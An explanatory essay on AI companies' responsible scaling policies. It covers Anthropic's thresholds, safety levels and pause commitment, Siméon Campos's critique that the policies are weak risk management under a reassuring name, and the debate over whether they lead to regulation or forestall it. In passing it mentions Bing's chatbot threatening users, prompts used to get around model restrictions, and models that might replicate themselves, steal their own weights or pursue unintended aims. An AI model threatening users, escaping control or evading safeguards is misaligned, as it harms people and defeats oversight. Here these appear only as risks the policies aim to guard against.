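# Responsible scaling policies: the charges of safety-washing and of replacing regulation

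## What a responsible scaling policy promises, and the three charges against it

A responsible scaling policy is a public document in which an AI company names the dangerous abilities that would require it to strengthen its safeguards, or to stop training or releasing models until stronger safeguards exist. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published similar policies under other names, and the general term for all twelve is "safety frameworks". Companies first adopted these policies voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and California now refer to them. Critics, notably the French non-profit SaferAI, charge that the policies made continued scaling look respectable, committed the companies to little, and weakened the case for legislation. Defenders answer that the companies were trying out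 rules that governments could later make binding.

### Scaling and dangerous abilities

Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), defined scaling as a broad increase in what AI systems can do, from either more computing power in training or better algorithms. Developers scale because larger training runs have produced more capable models, but the gains extend to dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal behind Anthropic's policy, gives an example from biology. A person with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous biological weapon already. A model that guided a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols would make that expertise available to many more people. The same ability would be valuable in medical research, so a developer cannot easily remove the harmful use and keep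 the medical one.

Nobody claimed to know how much scaling this would take. In 2023, Anthropic judged that Claude 2 showed early signs of the relevant abilities but did not pose a significant risk, and that the next generation of models might. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more computing power in initial training still improves models. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was enough to trigger the policies, although it is weaker evidence than a demonstration that a model can give such help.

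### The parts of a policy

A policy starts from a capability threshold, a described ability that triggers a required safeguard. Anthropic's first threshold for biological weapons was one case of a broader threshold for misuse. A model would cross it if access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. Catastrophic harm meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two provisions made the threshold stricter. First, Anthropic had to count whatever the model could do after further tuning that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Tuning on that budget can almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals, so those refusals alone could not keep it below the threshold. Second, Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline, so a model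 could cross the threshold even if a rival's model already posed the same risk.

Anthropic did not attach a number to the word "substantially", but it did give one for its other threshold at the same level, which concerned models that can replicate themselves without human help. A model would reach that threshold by succeeding on half of a list of tasks.

An evaluation tests whether a model is near a threshold. Anthropic promised to run its evaluations every three months, and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had never improved, so it accounts for better algorithms as well as bigger machines. Anthropic meant the tests to give warning well before the real danger, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

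Suppose a test first comes out positive at one unit of effective compute, so the danger is assumed to begin at six. A model tested just below one unit would come out negative, but it would be tested again by four units at the latest, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger point. This margin depends on the buffer being six. Outsiders could not check that for biological weapons, because Anthropic was still developing the tests and had published none of them. It planned to work with biosecurity experts to decide which attacks to worry about, then which abilities would make those attacks more likely, then which measurable signs would give warning, and it acknowledged disagreement at every stage.

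If the biological test came out positive, Anthropic would need two kinds of safeguards. To keep training the model, it would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that even states could steal them only at significant expense. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, world-class experts would have to spend many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously useful help with a catastrophic attack, and fail. Anthropic was therefore promising a particular result, whereas a company that promised only to run the test could do badly and still release the model.

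Under the pause commitment, which Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, the company would pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if a model gained a dangerous ability before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. If a test came back positive and security was inadequate, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Training would stay paused until adequate security was in place if the model was close to dangerous. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would then consider deleting them.

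Much therefore depended on who made these judgements, and all of them were people inside the company. A designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure Anthropic kept its commitments and report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The policy mentioned external audits only in a tentative sketch of what much more dangerous models might require.

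The last part is the amendment procedure. Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, and the company had to record changes in the document before acting on them. It also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

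### From ARC Evals to twelve companies

The design came from ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and now the independent organisation METR. It published its proposal a week after Anthropic's policy appeared, but Anthropic, announcing the policy, credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The proposal put five questions to a developer:

- Limits: which observations about dangerous abilities would show that further scaling is unsafe?
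- Protections: which present safeguards are needed to contain the risk?
- Evaluation: how will the developer catch early warning signs in time?
- Response: will it pause if abilities pass the limits before protections can catch up?
- Accountability: how can others verify that it keeps its commitments, criticise them, and be sure that it does not change them hastily or out of sight?

Of these questions, version 1.0 covered response in the most detail. Its limit for biology was a threshold described in words, with tests to come later, and its accountability measures were mostly internal reporting.

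ARC Evals hoped its proposal would satisfy both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worry premature, since a developer would halt only on evidence of danger. ARC Evals acknowledged that this requires accurate tests. The proposal also has a broader escape clause than Anthropic's. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it found its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying for regulation, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

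Anthropic arranged its version in AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be useful, or that offer little beyond what a search engine provides; Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level. ASL-3 begins at the biological threshold. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, a method it compared to building an aeroplane in flight. Unlike the pathogens handled at the highest biosafety level, ASL-4 models did not yet exist.

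Other companies followed, many of them after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen developers agreed to publish a framework (four more joined later). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve: Anthropic's RSP, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. The policies differ in content. In METR's count of December 2025, nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's RSP has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

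### Safety-washing and weak policies

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as safer than the evidence shows, to gain trust or avoid control. The word follows "greenwashing", and both practices thrive when outsiders cannot easily verify technical statements. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) traces both greenwashing and inflated claims about AI to such statements. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for developers and researchers who claim progress on safety when their models have only become more capable.

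Under the wider definition, a company is safety-washing only if it claims more than the evidence supports and wants something from the claim. A policy can be weak without either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth", which leaves open whether anyone misrepresented them. Anthropic described its first policy as a best guess and conceded that its biological evaluations were fundamentally difficult, so anyone who took the document as proof of safety went beyond what Anthropic wrote. A detailed policy could still be safety-washing if the company advertised it and then ignored it.

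There is rarely a public record of a company's motives, but outsiders can compare what it tells governments and customers about its policy with what the policy requires. They can also see what the company does when compliance becomes expensive.

### What would count as evidence

The charge about the name is that "responsible" presumes that continued scaling is responsible, which a policy ought to leave open. Oliver Habryka, whom *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes, said much of his concern was with the term itself, and the same commentary offers "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an acceptable alternative. Only Anthropic's title, among the twelve, contains the word, so the charge applies to the other companies only if it extends to "safety" and "preparedness". The charge is stronger if officials, investors or journalists trusted companies for having a policy without asking what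 was in it, and weaker if they read the documents, distinguished strong ones from weak ones, and withheld trust accordingly. The British government adopted the phrase "Responsible Capability Scaling" in 2023, which shows that the vocabulary spread but not whether scrutiny declined as a result.

Critics of the thresholds say that a company can reinterpret them when they would restrict what it does. A developer could decide that an awkward test result doesn't meet the wording "substantially increase", or rewrite the threshold before a model reaches it. The charge would be strongest if a company lowered a requirement as a model approached it, especially without saying so. It would be weaker if a company had applied its threshold to its own significant disadvantage, or if independent reviewers had reached the same verdict as the company from the same test results.

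Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and checked which changes the companies' own accounts disclosed. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. This is suggestive, but the measure doesn't distinguish requirements dropped because they proved useless from those dropped because they were about to constrain the company. Also, one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass of the coding, and no second person did the coding independently.

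The remaining charge is forestalling, which means weakening the demand for a law by acting voluntarily first. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, records the objection that the policies relieve regulatory pressure, along with the complaint that they move the burden of proof from the people building dangerous systems to the people worried about them. Evidence for the charge would include lawmakers citing the policies as grounds for doing nothing, or companies citing their own policies when opposing a bill. Companies backing binding rules stricter than their own policies would be evidence against it. The passage of a law is limited evidence either way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states enacted modest measures resembling industry practice while the most demanding bills failed. A critic can conclude that industry limited how strict the laws could be,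 and a defender can just as easily conclude that the policies successfully tested measures before they became law.

Defenders claim that voluntary policies are a testbed for regulation. ARC Evals expected developers to adopt them within months and outsiders to compare and criticise them. It expected regulators then to draw on the tested procedures and the people who had run them, probably while demanding higher standards. It wrote that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation, and edited the paragraph saying so on 26 October 2023 after readers worried that it would seem to say the opposite. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic went further and called the policies "pauses done right". The testbed claim holds only if lawmakers learned from the companies' experience and used what they learned, for example by requiring a test that had worked or closing a gap that the trial exposed. A law that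 merely required companies to publish whatever policy they liked would be poor evidence of learning. So would a trial whose results stayed private. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that there were still few outside assessments of compliance, little public information to base them on, and no standardised external audits.

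## October 2023: the objection that the policies were weak risk management with a reassuring name

On 25 October, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, SaferAI founder Siméon Campos posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) under the name simeon_c. The post argued that other dangerous industries already had a better method of managing risk. By his own account, Campos had spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months helping to write AI standards, but only a few dozen hours on the scaling policies. He approved of some of their principles, such as setting safety requirements that a company must meet before it can continue. But he complained that Anthropic and ARC Evals had built a weaker version of ordinary risk management and given it a name that made it sound sufficient.

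### The missing steps

In Campos's account, risk management means showing that a risk is below a level that someone has declared acceptable. A developer that doesn't understand its system can't show this, so it has failed at risk management even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers can argue that a nuclear power plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe, because they know how the plant works and how it can fail. Nobody could make that argument for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

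Some readers would reply that whoever claims there is a danger has to prove it. Campos pointed to smaller failures that had already happened. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and no developer could reliably stop people from using prompts to get around a model's restrictions. He compared these failures to the seal damage that engineers saw on space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, treated that damage as a warning, however many flights had landed safely, because the design did not allow for it and nobody fully understood it.

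Campos's main comparison was with ISO 31000, the general risk management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization. The table compares the usual steps of risk management with what Anthropic's first policy contained.

| Step | Standard risk management | Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Set a tolerance | State how likely and how severe a harm the organisation will accept | A severity (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars), but no likelihood |
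| Identify risks | Search systematically for everything that could go wrong | Two sources of catastrophe: misuse, and models that act and replicate on their own |
| Assess risks | Estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and compare them with the tolerance | Tests of what the model can do |
| Treat risks | Add safeguards until the remaining risk is within the tolerance | A list of safeguards for each level, some with a required result |
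| Monitor | Check that the assessment still holds | Repeated tests, every three months and at every fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Report | Inform the people exposed to the risk | Prompt reports to the board and the Trust; public results after release, where possible |

Anthropic had therefore supplied only half of a risk threshold. It gave no likelihood, which affects every later step, because nobody can say when the safeguards are strong enough without one. Anthropic required ASL-3 models to be secure enough that a state could steal one only at significant expense. Campos took this to mean that Russia or China would have a significant chance of succeeding, and he asked how much harm would follow. Anthropic had also listed its ASL-3 safeguards before it finished working out how to measure the biological danger. Campos doubted that the company would throw out the list and stop for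 two years if the measurements were alarming.

Campos wanted companies to keep testing for dangerous abilities as a form of monitoring. A test result shows what a model did under test, and someone still has to argue that a model with that result is safe to have in the world. ARC Evals had suggested a limit for biology that a model would cross if it enabled most people with any life sciences degree to match what specialists with doctorates can do without AI. Campos asked why the limit was a majority. A tenth of all life sciences graduates would still be a great many people, and the proposal gave no estimate of the risk to show whether enabling a tenth was acceptable.

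Following ISO 31000 would not by itself have made Anthropic's policy strict. Campos acknowledged that most people working on European standards considered ISO 31000 weak. An organisation that follows it chooses how much risk to tolerate, and may retain a risk or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. A company could therefore follow the guideline and still expose the public to a large danger. However, it would have to state its criteria for judging that danger acceptable, and critics could then dispute those criteria.

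### What "unlikely" can hide

The first of Campos's three main complaints was unquantified language. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" by itself, and unlikely to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. He asked whether this meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarmingly high, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a figure below 1 in 1,000. The policy's next sentence is also unquantified. In it, Anthropic wrote that if someone stole such a model, there would be a "significant risk" of catastrophic misuse and a "small risk" that the model would survive and spread. If a disaster followed, the company could call it bad luck, and without numbers nobody could show otherwise.

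A hypothetical example illustrates how much these words can cover. Two analysts each estimate the yearly chance that someone steals an ASL-3 model and the theft leads to a catastrophe. Each multiplies the chance of theft, the chance that the stolen model then leaks more widely, and the chance that someone uses a leaked copy to cause a catastrophe.

| Invented figures | Theft in a year | Leak after theft | Catastrophic use after leak | Result |
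|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.02% a year |
| Second analyst | 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.75% a year |

The analysts never differ by more than a factor of five on any one step, yet their results differ by a factor of about 37. Both could honestly call the catastrophe unlikely. Campos noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%. The first analyst's result is twice that figure and the second's is 75 times it. A reactor core can melt without killing anyone outside the plant, whereas Anthropic's definition of catastrophe starts at thousands of deaths, which is, if anything, a reason to demand a lower figure for AI.

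With a stated tolerance, the company could also work out how good its security had to be. If it accepted a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe by this route, it could tolerate a 5% yearly chance of theft on the first analyst's figures for leaks and misuse, but would have to bring that chance down to 0.4% on the second's. The analysts would still disagree, but they would know their disagreement was about what happens after a theft, and could look for evidence on that. The main argument for risk thresholds over capability thresholds alone is that they let the company base its safeguards on the harm it is trying to prevent.

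### Dangers outside the tests

Campos's second complaint was that companies claimed to scale responsibly without any process for finding dangers they had not thought of. He gave the example of Chernobyl, whose engineers had not believed such an accident was possible. A list of capability thresholds has the same weakness, because it covers only anticipated dangers.

Anthropic largely conceded this. It wrote that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, and that it had concentrated on the catastrophes it thought likely to come first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. The second condition is practical, but it leaves out serious dangers that are hard to test for. Campos mentioned one such danger, combinations of abilities that are each harmless alone. Anthropic did foresee that many models working together might be hard to assess, but it raised this only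 as a difficulty for its future ASL-4 tests.

To illustrate the possible stakes, Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported answers above 1% and up to 5%, on the assumption that developers could measure abilities no better than they could in 2023. He did not say how many people he asked, and because he campaigns on AI risk, the people he knows are probably more worried than experts in general. No catastrophe has occurred since Anthropic first released models under ASL-3 safeguards, but this is little evidence either way, because even with a 5% yearly risk, there is a 95% chance that a given year will pass without one.

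He also proposed a better way to get such figures. An independent body would choose forecasters, risk management experts and AI risk experts who represented a range of views and had no conflict of interest. They would estimate:

- the yearly chance that each of five states (China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Iran) would steal an ASL-3 system;
- the chances that a stolen system would then leak, or that someone would use it to build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks;
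- the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 gave a warning;
- the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse.

The panel would publish its method. Campos acknowledged that it might have to keep some answers private, because publishing an estimate of how easily a state could steal a model might encourage one to try.

### The "white knight clause"

Campos's third complaint was about an escape clause that ARC Evals had suggested, which he called the "white knight clause". It would let a developer continue past its own limits if it considered its rivals more dangerous. He accepted that some companies are safer than others, but argued that every company sees itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they have to be at the frontier to learn how to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they prevent a few firms from holding all the power.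 If all five can invoke the clause, none of them has to keep to its limits when competition is fiercest.

ARC Evals would have required the developer to justify itself to the authorities. Campos gave this little weight, since a government so inactive that a company has to step in is unlikely to restrain that company. He also thought no company should decide for everyone else that a higher risk of catastrophe is acceptable. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version of the provision, for extreme emergencies.

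One argument for such a clause is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. If the company already knows it would not stop in those circumstances, it is more honest to say so in advance. Campos did not deny the problem of competition, and suggested that companies admit that a firm making very strong promises alone would fall behind. They could also promise to adopt sufficient safeguards if every large developer did the same, with reliable enforcement and government approval for an exception to antitrust law.

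An escape clause lets a company weaken a strong promise if rivals misbehave. Campos's alternative is for companies to promise less at first and commit to more if rivals cooperate. This would keep the public from relying on a protection that might disappear under pressure, but it would not oblige any single company to halt until the others agreed. Companies have continued to treat the subject as important. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

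### The name, and its route to Bletchley Park

Campos argued that the term "responsible scaling" implies, before anyone has run the safety test, that scaling will continue and only the manner is undecided. Some of Anthropic's wording supports him. The company described its goal as "not to prohibit development of these models, but rather to safely enable their use". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would be pointless if stopping were never an option. However, the pause was to last until the safeguards were ready, and the plan assumed that they eventually could be, while Campos and others expected AI to reach a level of risk that nobody would be able to manage in the foreseeable future.

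Campos proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. It drops the reference to scaling and makes clear that compliance is voluntary, but "safety" may reassure a casual reader as much as "responsible" does. Perhaps for that reason, he also wanted every policy to open by stating that the company could not show it to be sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as law. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* argues more narrowly that Anthropic had something approaching a responsible policy for deployment, meaning the release of models that are safe to possess in the first place, but that no company had come close to a responsible policy on which models to train.

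By the time Campos wrote, the British government was using a version of the phrase. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government asked about nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) has the same heading and contains answers the company had already given in a letter of 5 October, sixteen days after its policy took effect. It is unclear whether the company influenced the government or the reverse, because Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of both ARC Evals' framework and emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

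On 27 October, two days after the essay appeared, the government published its guidance, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Officials kept the reassuring phrase but put much of ordinary risk management underneath it. Among the practices they listed were:

- trying to assess all plausible and consequential risks, including severe ones of low probability;
- setting risk thresholds that limit how much risk is acceptable, in consultation with outsiders;
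- defining each threshold so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it;
- assessing the remaining risk after adding safeguards, possibly against a criterion such as "as low as reasonably practicable".

This answers several of Campos's complaints, at least on paper. The requirement that observers agree is also a fair test of vague wording, and Anthropic's "substantially increase" would probably fail it. But the government did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and it left companies to judge which ones applied to them. Its own example of an objective was to avoid releasing a system that "significantly increases" the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, which needs as much further definition as Anthropic's phrase.

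### Anthropic's policy against the British guidance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, made a closer comparison. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) measured Anthropic's policy against the practices its researchers considered essential. To choose these practices, four researchers each independently picked six items from the government's list, then discussed their differences. They kept the items that at least half of them thought essential, and had seven after merging two. Their verdicts on the policy were their own qualitative judgements.

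The researchers called Anthropic's policy a commendable first step and recommended that other companies copy several parts of it, including the pause commitment and the practice of forecasting future models' capabilities as well as testing current models. They also wanted other companies to follow Anthropic in adding safeguards until they reached a stated result, rather than only listing procedures. But they thought the policy involved outsiders too little. Anthropic had no general commitment to tell governments when a model crossed a threshold, and it planned outside verification only for ASL-4, while the researchers wanted it from ASL-3.

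Their main criticism was close to Campos's. They wanted thresholds that stated an absolute risk, and they looked to other industries for figures. A survey by Flamberg and others had collected the maximum risks that regulators and industry bodies tolerate for accidents killing at least 1,000 people. These ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, and the levels those bodies considered broadly acceptable were generally a hundred times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that companies choose a figure in the maximum range for ASL-4 and one a hundred times lower for ASL-3. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 would then treat a model as ASL-3 once it added a 1 in a million yearly chance of such a disaster.

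On the critics' reading, Anthropic's early idea for ASL-4 allowed far more risk. It described a model that had become the primary source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons, which they took to mean that the AI risk would equal all the other risk in that area. They cited research that put the chance of a catastrophic biological event without AI at about 1 in 100 a year, which would make the threshold a hundred times higher than the loosest maximum in the survey. A relative threshold like this also rises and falls with the background risk, and it lets a company choose whichever estimate of that risk suits it.

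The hundredfold gap is less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic had called its ASL-4 description an early guess, and any estimate of that baseline, including the 1 in 100 figure, is open to dispute. The researchers also applied their thresholds to a model's risk before any safeguards, whereas a reactor's core damage figure takes its safety systems into account. A model could therefore cross their ASL-3 threshold while posing much less danger in practice than a nuclear plant with the same risk figure. The thresholds are a cautious trigger for safeguards, but they don't establish how much risk to the public is acceptable once the safeguards are working.

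### Whether the name changed anyone's judgement

Campos wrote that the name was heavily misleading policymakers, but he did not name any. There is some evidence for his claim in the UK Government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action". When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, scored the companies' submissions, it found that only Anthropic had published such a policy. Other companies may have been doing similar work in private, but the public had no evidence of this beyond the government's statement.

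The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Anthropic 82% overall and Amazon 58%. It noted that Anthropic did particularly well under responsible capability scaling "as the only company to have yet published a policy". This comes close to rewarding a company for having a document at all. But the comparison was also fair, because Anthropic had detailed commitments in that area and the others had none, so the score doesn't show that the word "responsible" influenced the assessment.

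The record of the summit suggests otherwise. The session on these policies was titled "What should frontier AI developers do to scale capability responsibly?", which contains the assumption Campos complained about, but participants questioned that assumption. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they were still debating how much developers should scale and whether scaling was inevitable. Donelan, who chaired the session, recorded that the companies' policies had to improve within months and were no replacement for regulation. In another session, on losing control of AI, participants raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development.

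Outside commentators were not reassured either. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* judged none of the companies' policies close to adequate, though some were better than others in important ways, and noted that the government had not asked for independent risk assessments. In *Figuring on Biggering*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technologies, argued that governments should not base policy on a company's definition of the problem. Many of the risks of scale depend on how widely people use a technology. One car endangers the people near it, for example, but thousands of cars change the design of a city. Tests of a model's abilities would miss harms that come from widespread use.

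Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, explicitly made the charge of safety-washing, but against the summit as a whole. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argued that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm comes from how the software interacts with people and other systems. He also distrusted companies' tests. When the Peanut Corporation of America found salmonella in its products in the 2000s, its chief executive told staff to retest until the result was negative, and nine people died. Anthropic's policy also let the company replace a positive test that it judged too cautious. Anthropic had to publish the change before resuming training, which would make abuse easier to notice, but its own staff would still make the judgement.

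None of this separates the effect of the name from the effect of the document. The people who wrote about the policies in detail had mostly read them, so the title was least likely to sway them. The charge is about busy ministers, investors and journalists who read only the title. A good test would show such readers the same policy under two names and compare how much they trusted it. Without such a test, the available evidence is that the phrase spread quickly into official use, but the officials who used it asked for more than the companies had offered.

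### Numbers for harms that have never happened

The obvious objection to Campos's method is that its probabilities would be spurious. No one has used a stolen AI model to kill thousands of people, so there is no record to calculate a rate from. Multiplying three guesses produces another guess, however precise it looks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that some risks may be hard to quantify even by subjective judgement and that companies could use thresholds described in words alongside numerical ones. The UK Government likewise advised companies to take seriously how hard it is to assess these risks reliably.

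Campos answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare disasters that they understood poorly, and they estimated the probabilities anyway. He thought the industry became more careful by practising. The comparison only partly supports his case, because nuclear engineers could build an estimate from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Campos himself attributed their confidence to how well they now understand their plants. Nobody has comparable data on how often a leaked model would lead to an attack.

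Campos accepted a scale of broad ranges rather than exact figures, and each range might span orders of magnitude. Even ranges as wide as a factor of ten would separate the two invented results above, and would have required Anthropic to say roughly what it meant by "unlikely". The greater danger is that a company would pick favourable inputs and publish a comforting total, which an official might find harder to question than a vague word. Numbers would therefore help only if outsiders could see and challenge each step, which is why Campos wanted an independent panel and a published method.

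An advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can check whether a model completes half of a list of tasks, whereas no test measures the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Under Campos's approach, a company would first state the harm it is prepared to risk, then choose abilities to test for and explain why a model without them stays within that limit. His objection applies to policies that contain only the tests. Anthropic later adopted language closer to his, though not necessarily his method. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 revision drew on risk management in other high-consequence industries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the aim as keeping risks "below acceptable levels", which outsiders can check only if the company says what level is acceptable.

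Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but says his comments are his own, thought the essay missed the point. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, and did not think anyone's support for them depended on believing they were sufficient. He thought the question was whether putting the policies into law would make better laws easier or harder to pass later. He expected it to make them easier, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments new occasions to legislate.

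This concession settles much of the technical dispute in Campos's favour and strengthens his complaint about the name. If even a defender inside Anthropic considered the policies insufficient, readers needed to know that, and they could not learn it from the name "responsible scaling". An insufficient policy may still be much better than none. Paul Christiano, who had developed the framework with ARC Evals, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduces risk, because it makes protective work urgent and a pause more likely if that work falls behind. Campos's reply relied on his expectation that the danger would rise so soon that governments which began with a weak rule would have little chance to correct it.

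## Late 2023: would the policies lead to law or take its place?

In October 2023, the leading defenders and critics of these policies agreed that AI needed regulation, and that voluntary promises alone would leave a serious risk of catastrophe. But defenders expected governments to build on the companies' policies and make them stricter, while critics expected companies to offer the policies in place of stricter rules, and governments to accept the offer.

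### From a company's promise to a law

The main defenders were close to the policies they defended. Like Christiano, Hubinger had worked on them himself, and had helped to draft Anthropic's version. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had spent several months encouraging companies to adopt such policies. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Put together, their argument has four steps:

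1. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about the danger can still agree to halt under certain conditions.
2. Christiano argued that a promise to halt makes safeguards urgent inside a company, which then has to work out the tests and protections in practice.
3. Hubinger hoped that other companies would follow, until only a reckless minority held out.
4. Governments, in Hubinger's account, would then make the policies compulsory for everyone and tighten them as researchers learned more.

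In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) described three groups who were unlikely to support an immediate pause. Some people find the danger far-fetched. Others take it seriously but expect safety research to keep up, partly because researchers can learn more from more capable models. A third group thinks the risk is small compared with the risk of the United States losing its lead. All of them could consistently promise to stop if a model turned out to be dangerous, since they either doubt that this will happen or expect to be ready when it does. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to agree that a halt might be necessary. People could revise the conditions later, and they could agree to one condition without ruling out others.

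His own preference was much stricter. He thought that if developers built very advanced systems soon, working roughly as they did in 2023, there was a more than 10% chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend). If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a legally enforced global pause on general improvements to AI and on making the chips used for large training runs. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or moving forward in small steps.

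But he worried about getting only part of such a pause. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to accumulate chips and improve their algorithms, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He guessed, with little confidence, that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would still be good, and that one imposed by executive orders, which the next president might reverse, would be bad.

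Christiano argued that once a company has promised not to train a more dangerous model without better security, everyone at the company who wants that model has a reason to want the security work finished. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated a probability well above 90% that Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was early enough to give warning before an irreversible catastrophe. But he also wanted outside audits of Anthropic's security and independent oversight of changes to the policy.

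He gave three reasons why voluntary policies could not replace regulation. Some developers would probably never adopt one, those that did would probably lack adequate oversight, and the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to choose. He thought a sufficiently competent government would already be regulating, perhaps by requiring better protections before anyone trained a larger model, or by limiting how fast the computing power used in training could grow.

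Still, he expected the policies to make such laws more likely by showing lawmakers what companies could already do, giving regulators procedures to start from, and making it more respectable to argue that AI needs serious precautions. He admitted he was not an expert on politics and relied partly on the impressions of people who knew more. He would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

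Christiano thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but he had more than voluntary promises in mind. When a commenter challenged the figure, he explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, with enough political will to restrict exports to countries that refused to take part. The commenter had guessed that even a strong treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, though he later accepted that regulation might do more than he had assumed.

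Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), written when Anthropic's policy was still the only one, gives the fullest account of how a promise could become a law. He presented this as one way for things to go well, but did not expect it to happen by default. He wanted to press companies and governments at the same time, but had seen more progress from starting with companies. He argued that if 80% of an industry has accepted a safety standard and the other 20% is charging ahead, governments know to impose the standard on everyone. He also argued that companies would agree more readily to restrictions on future models than to restrictions on the ones already earning them money.

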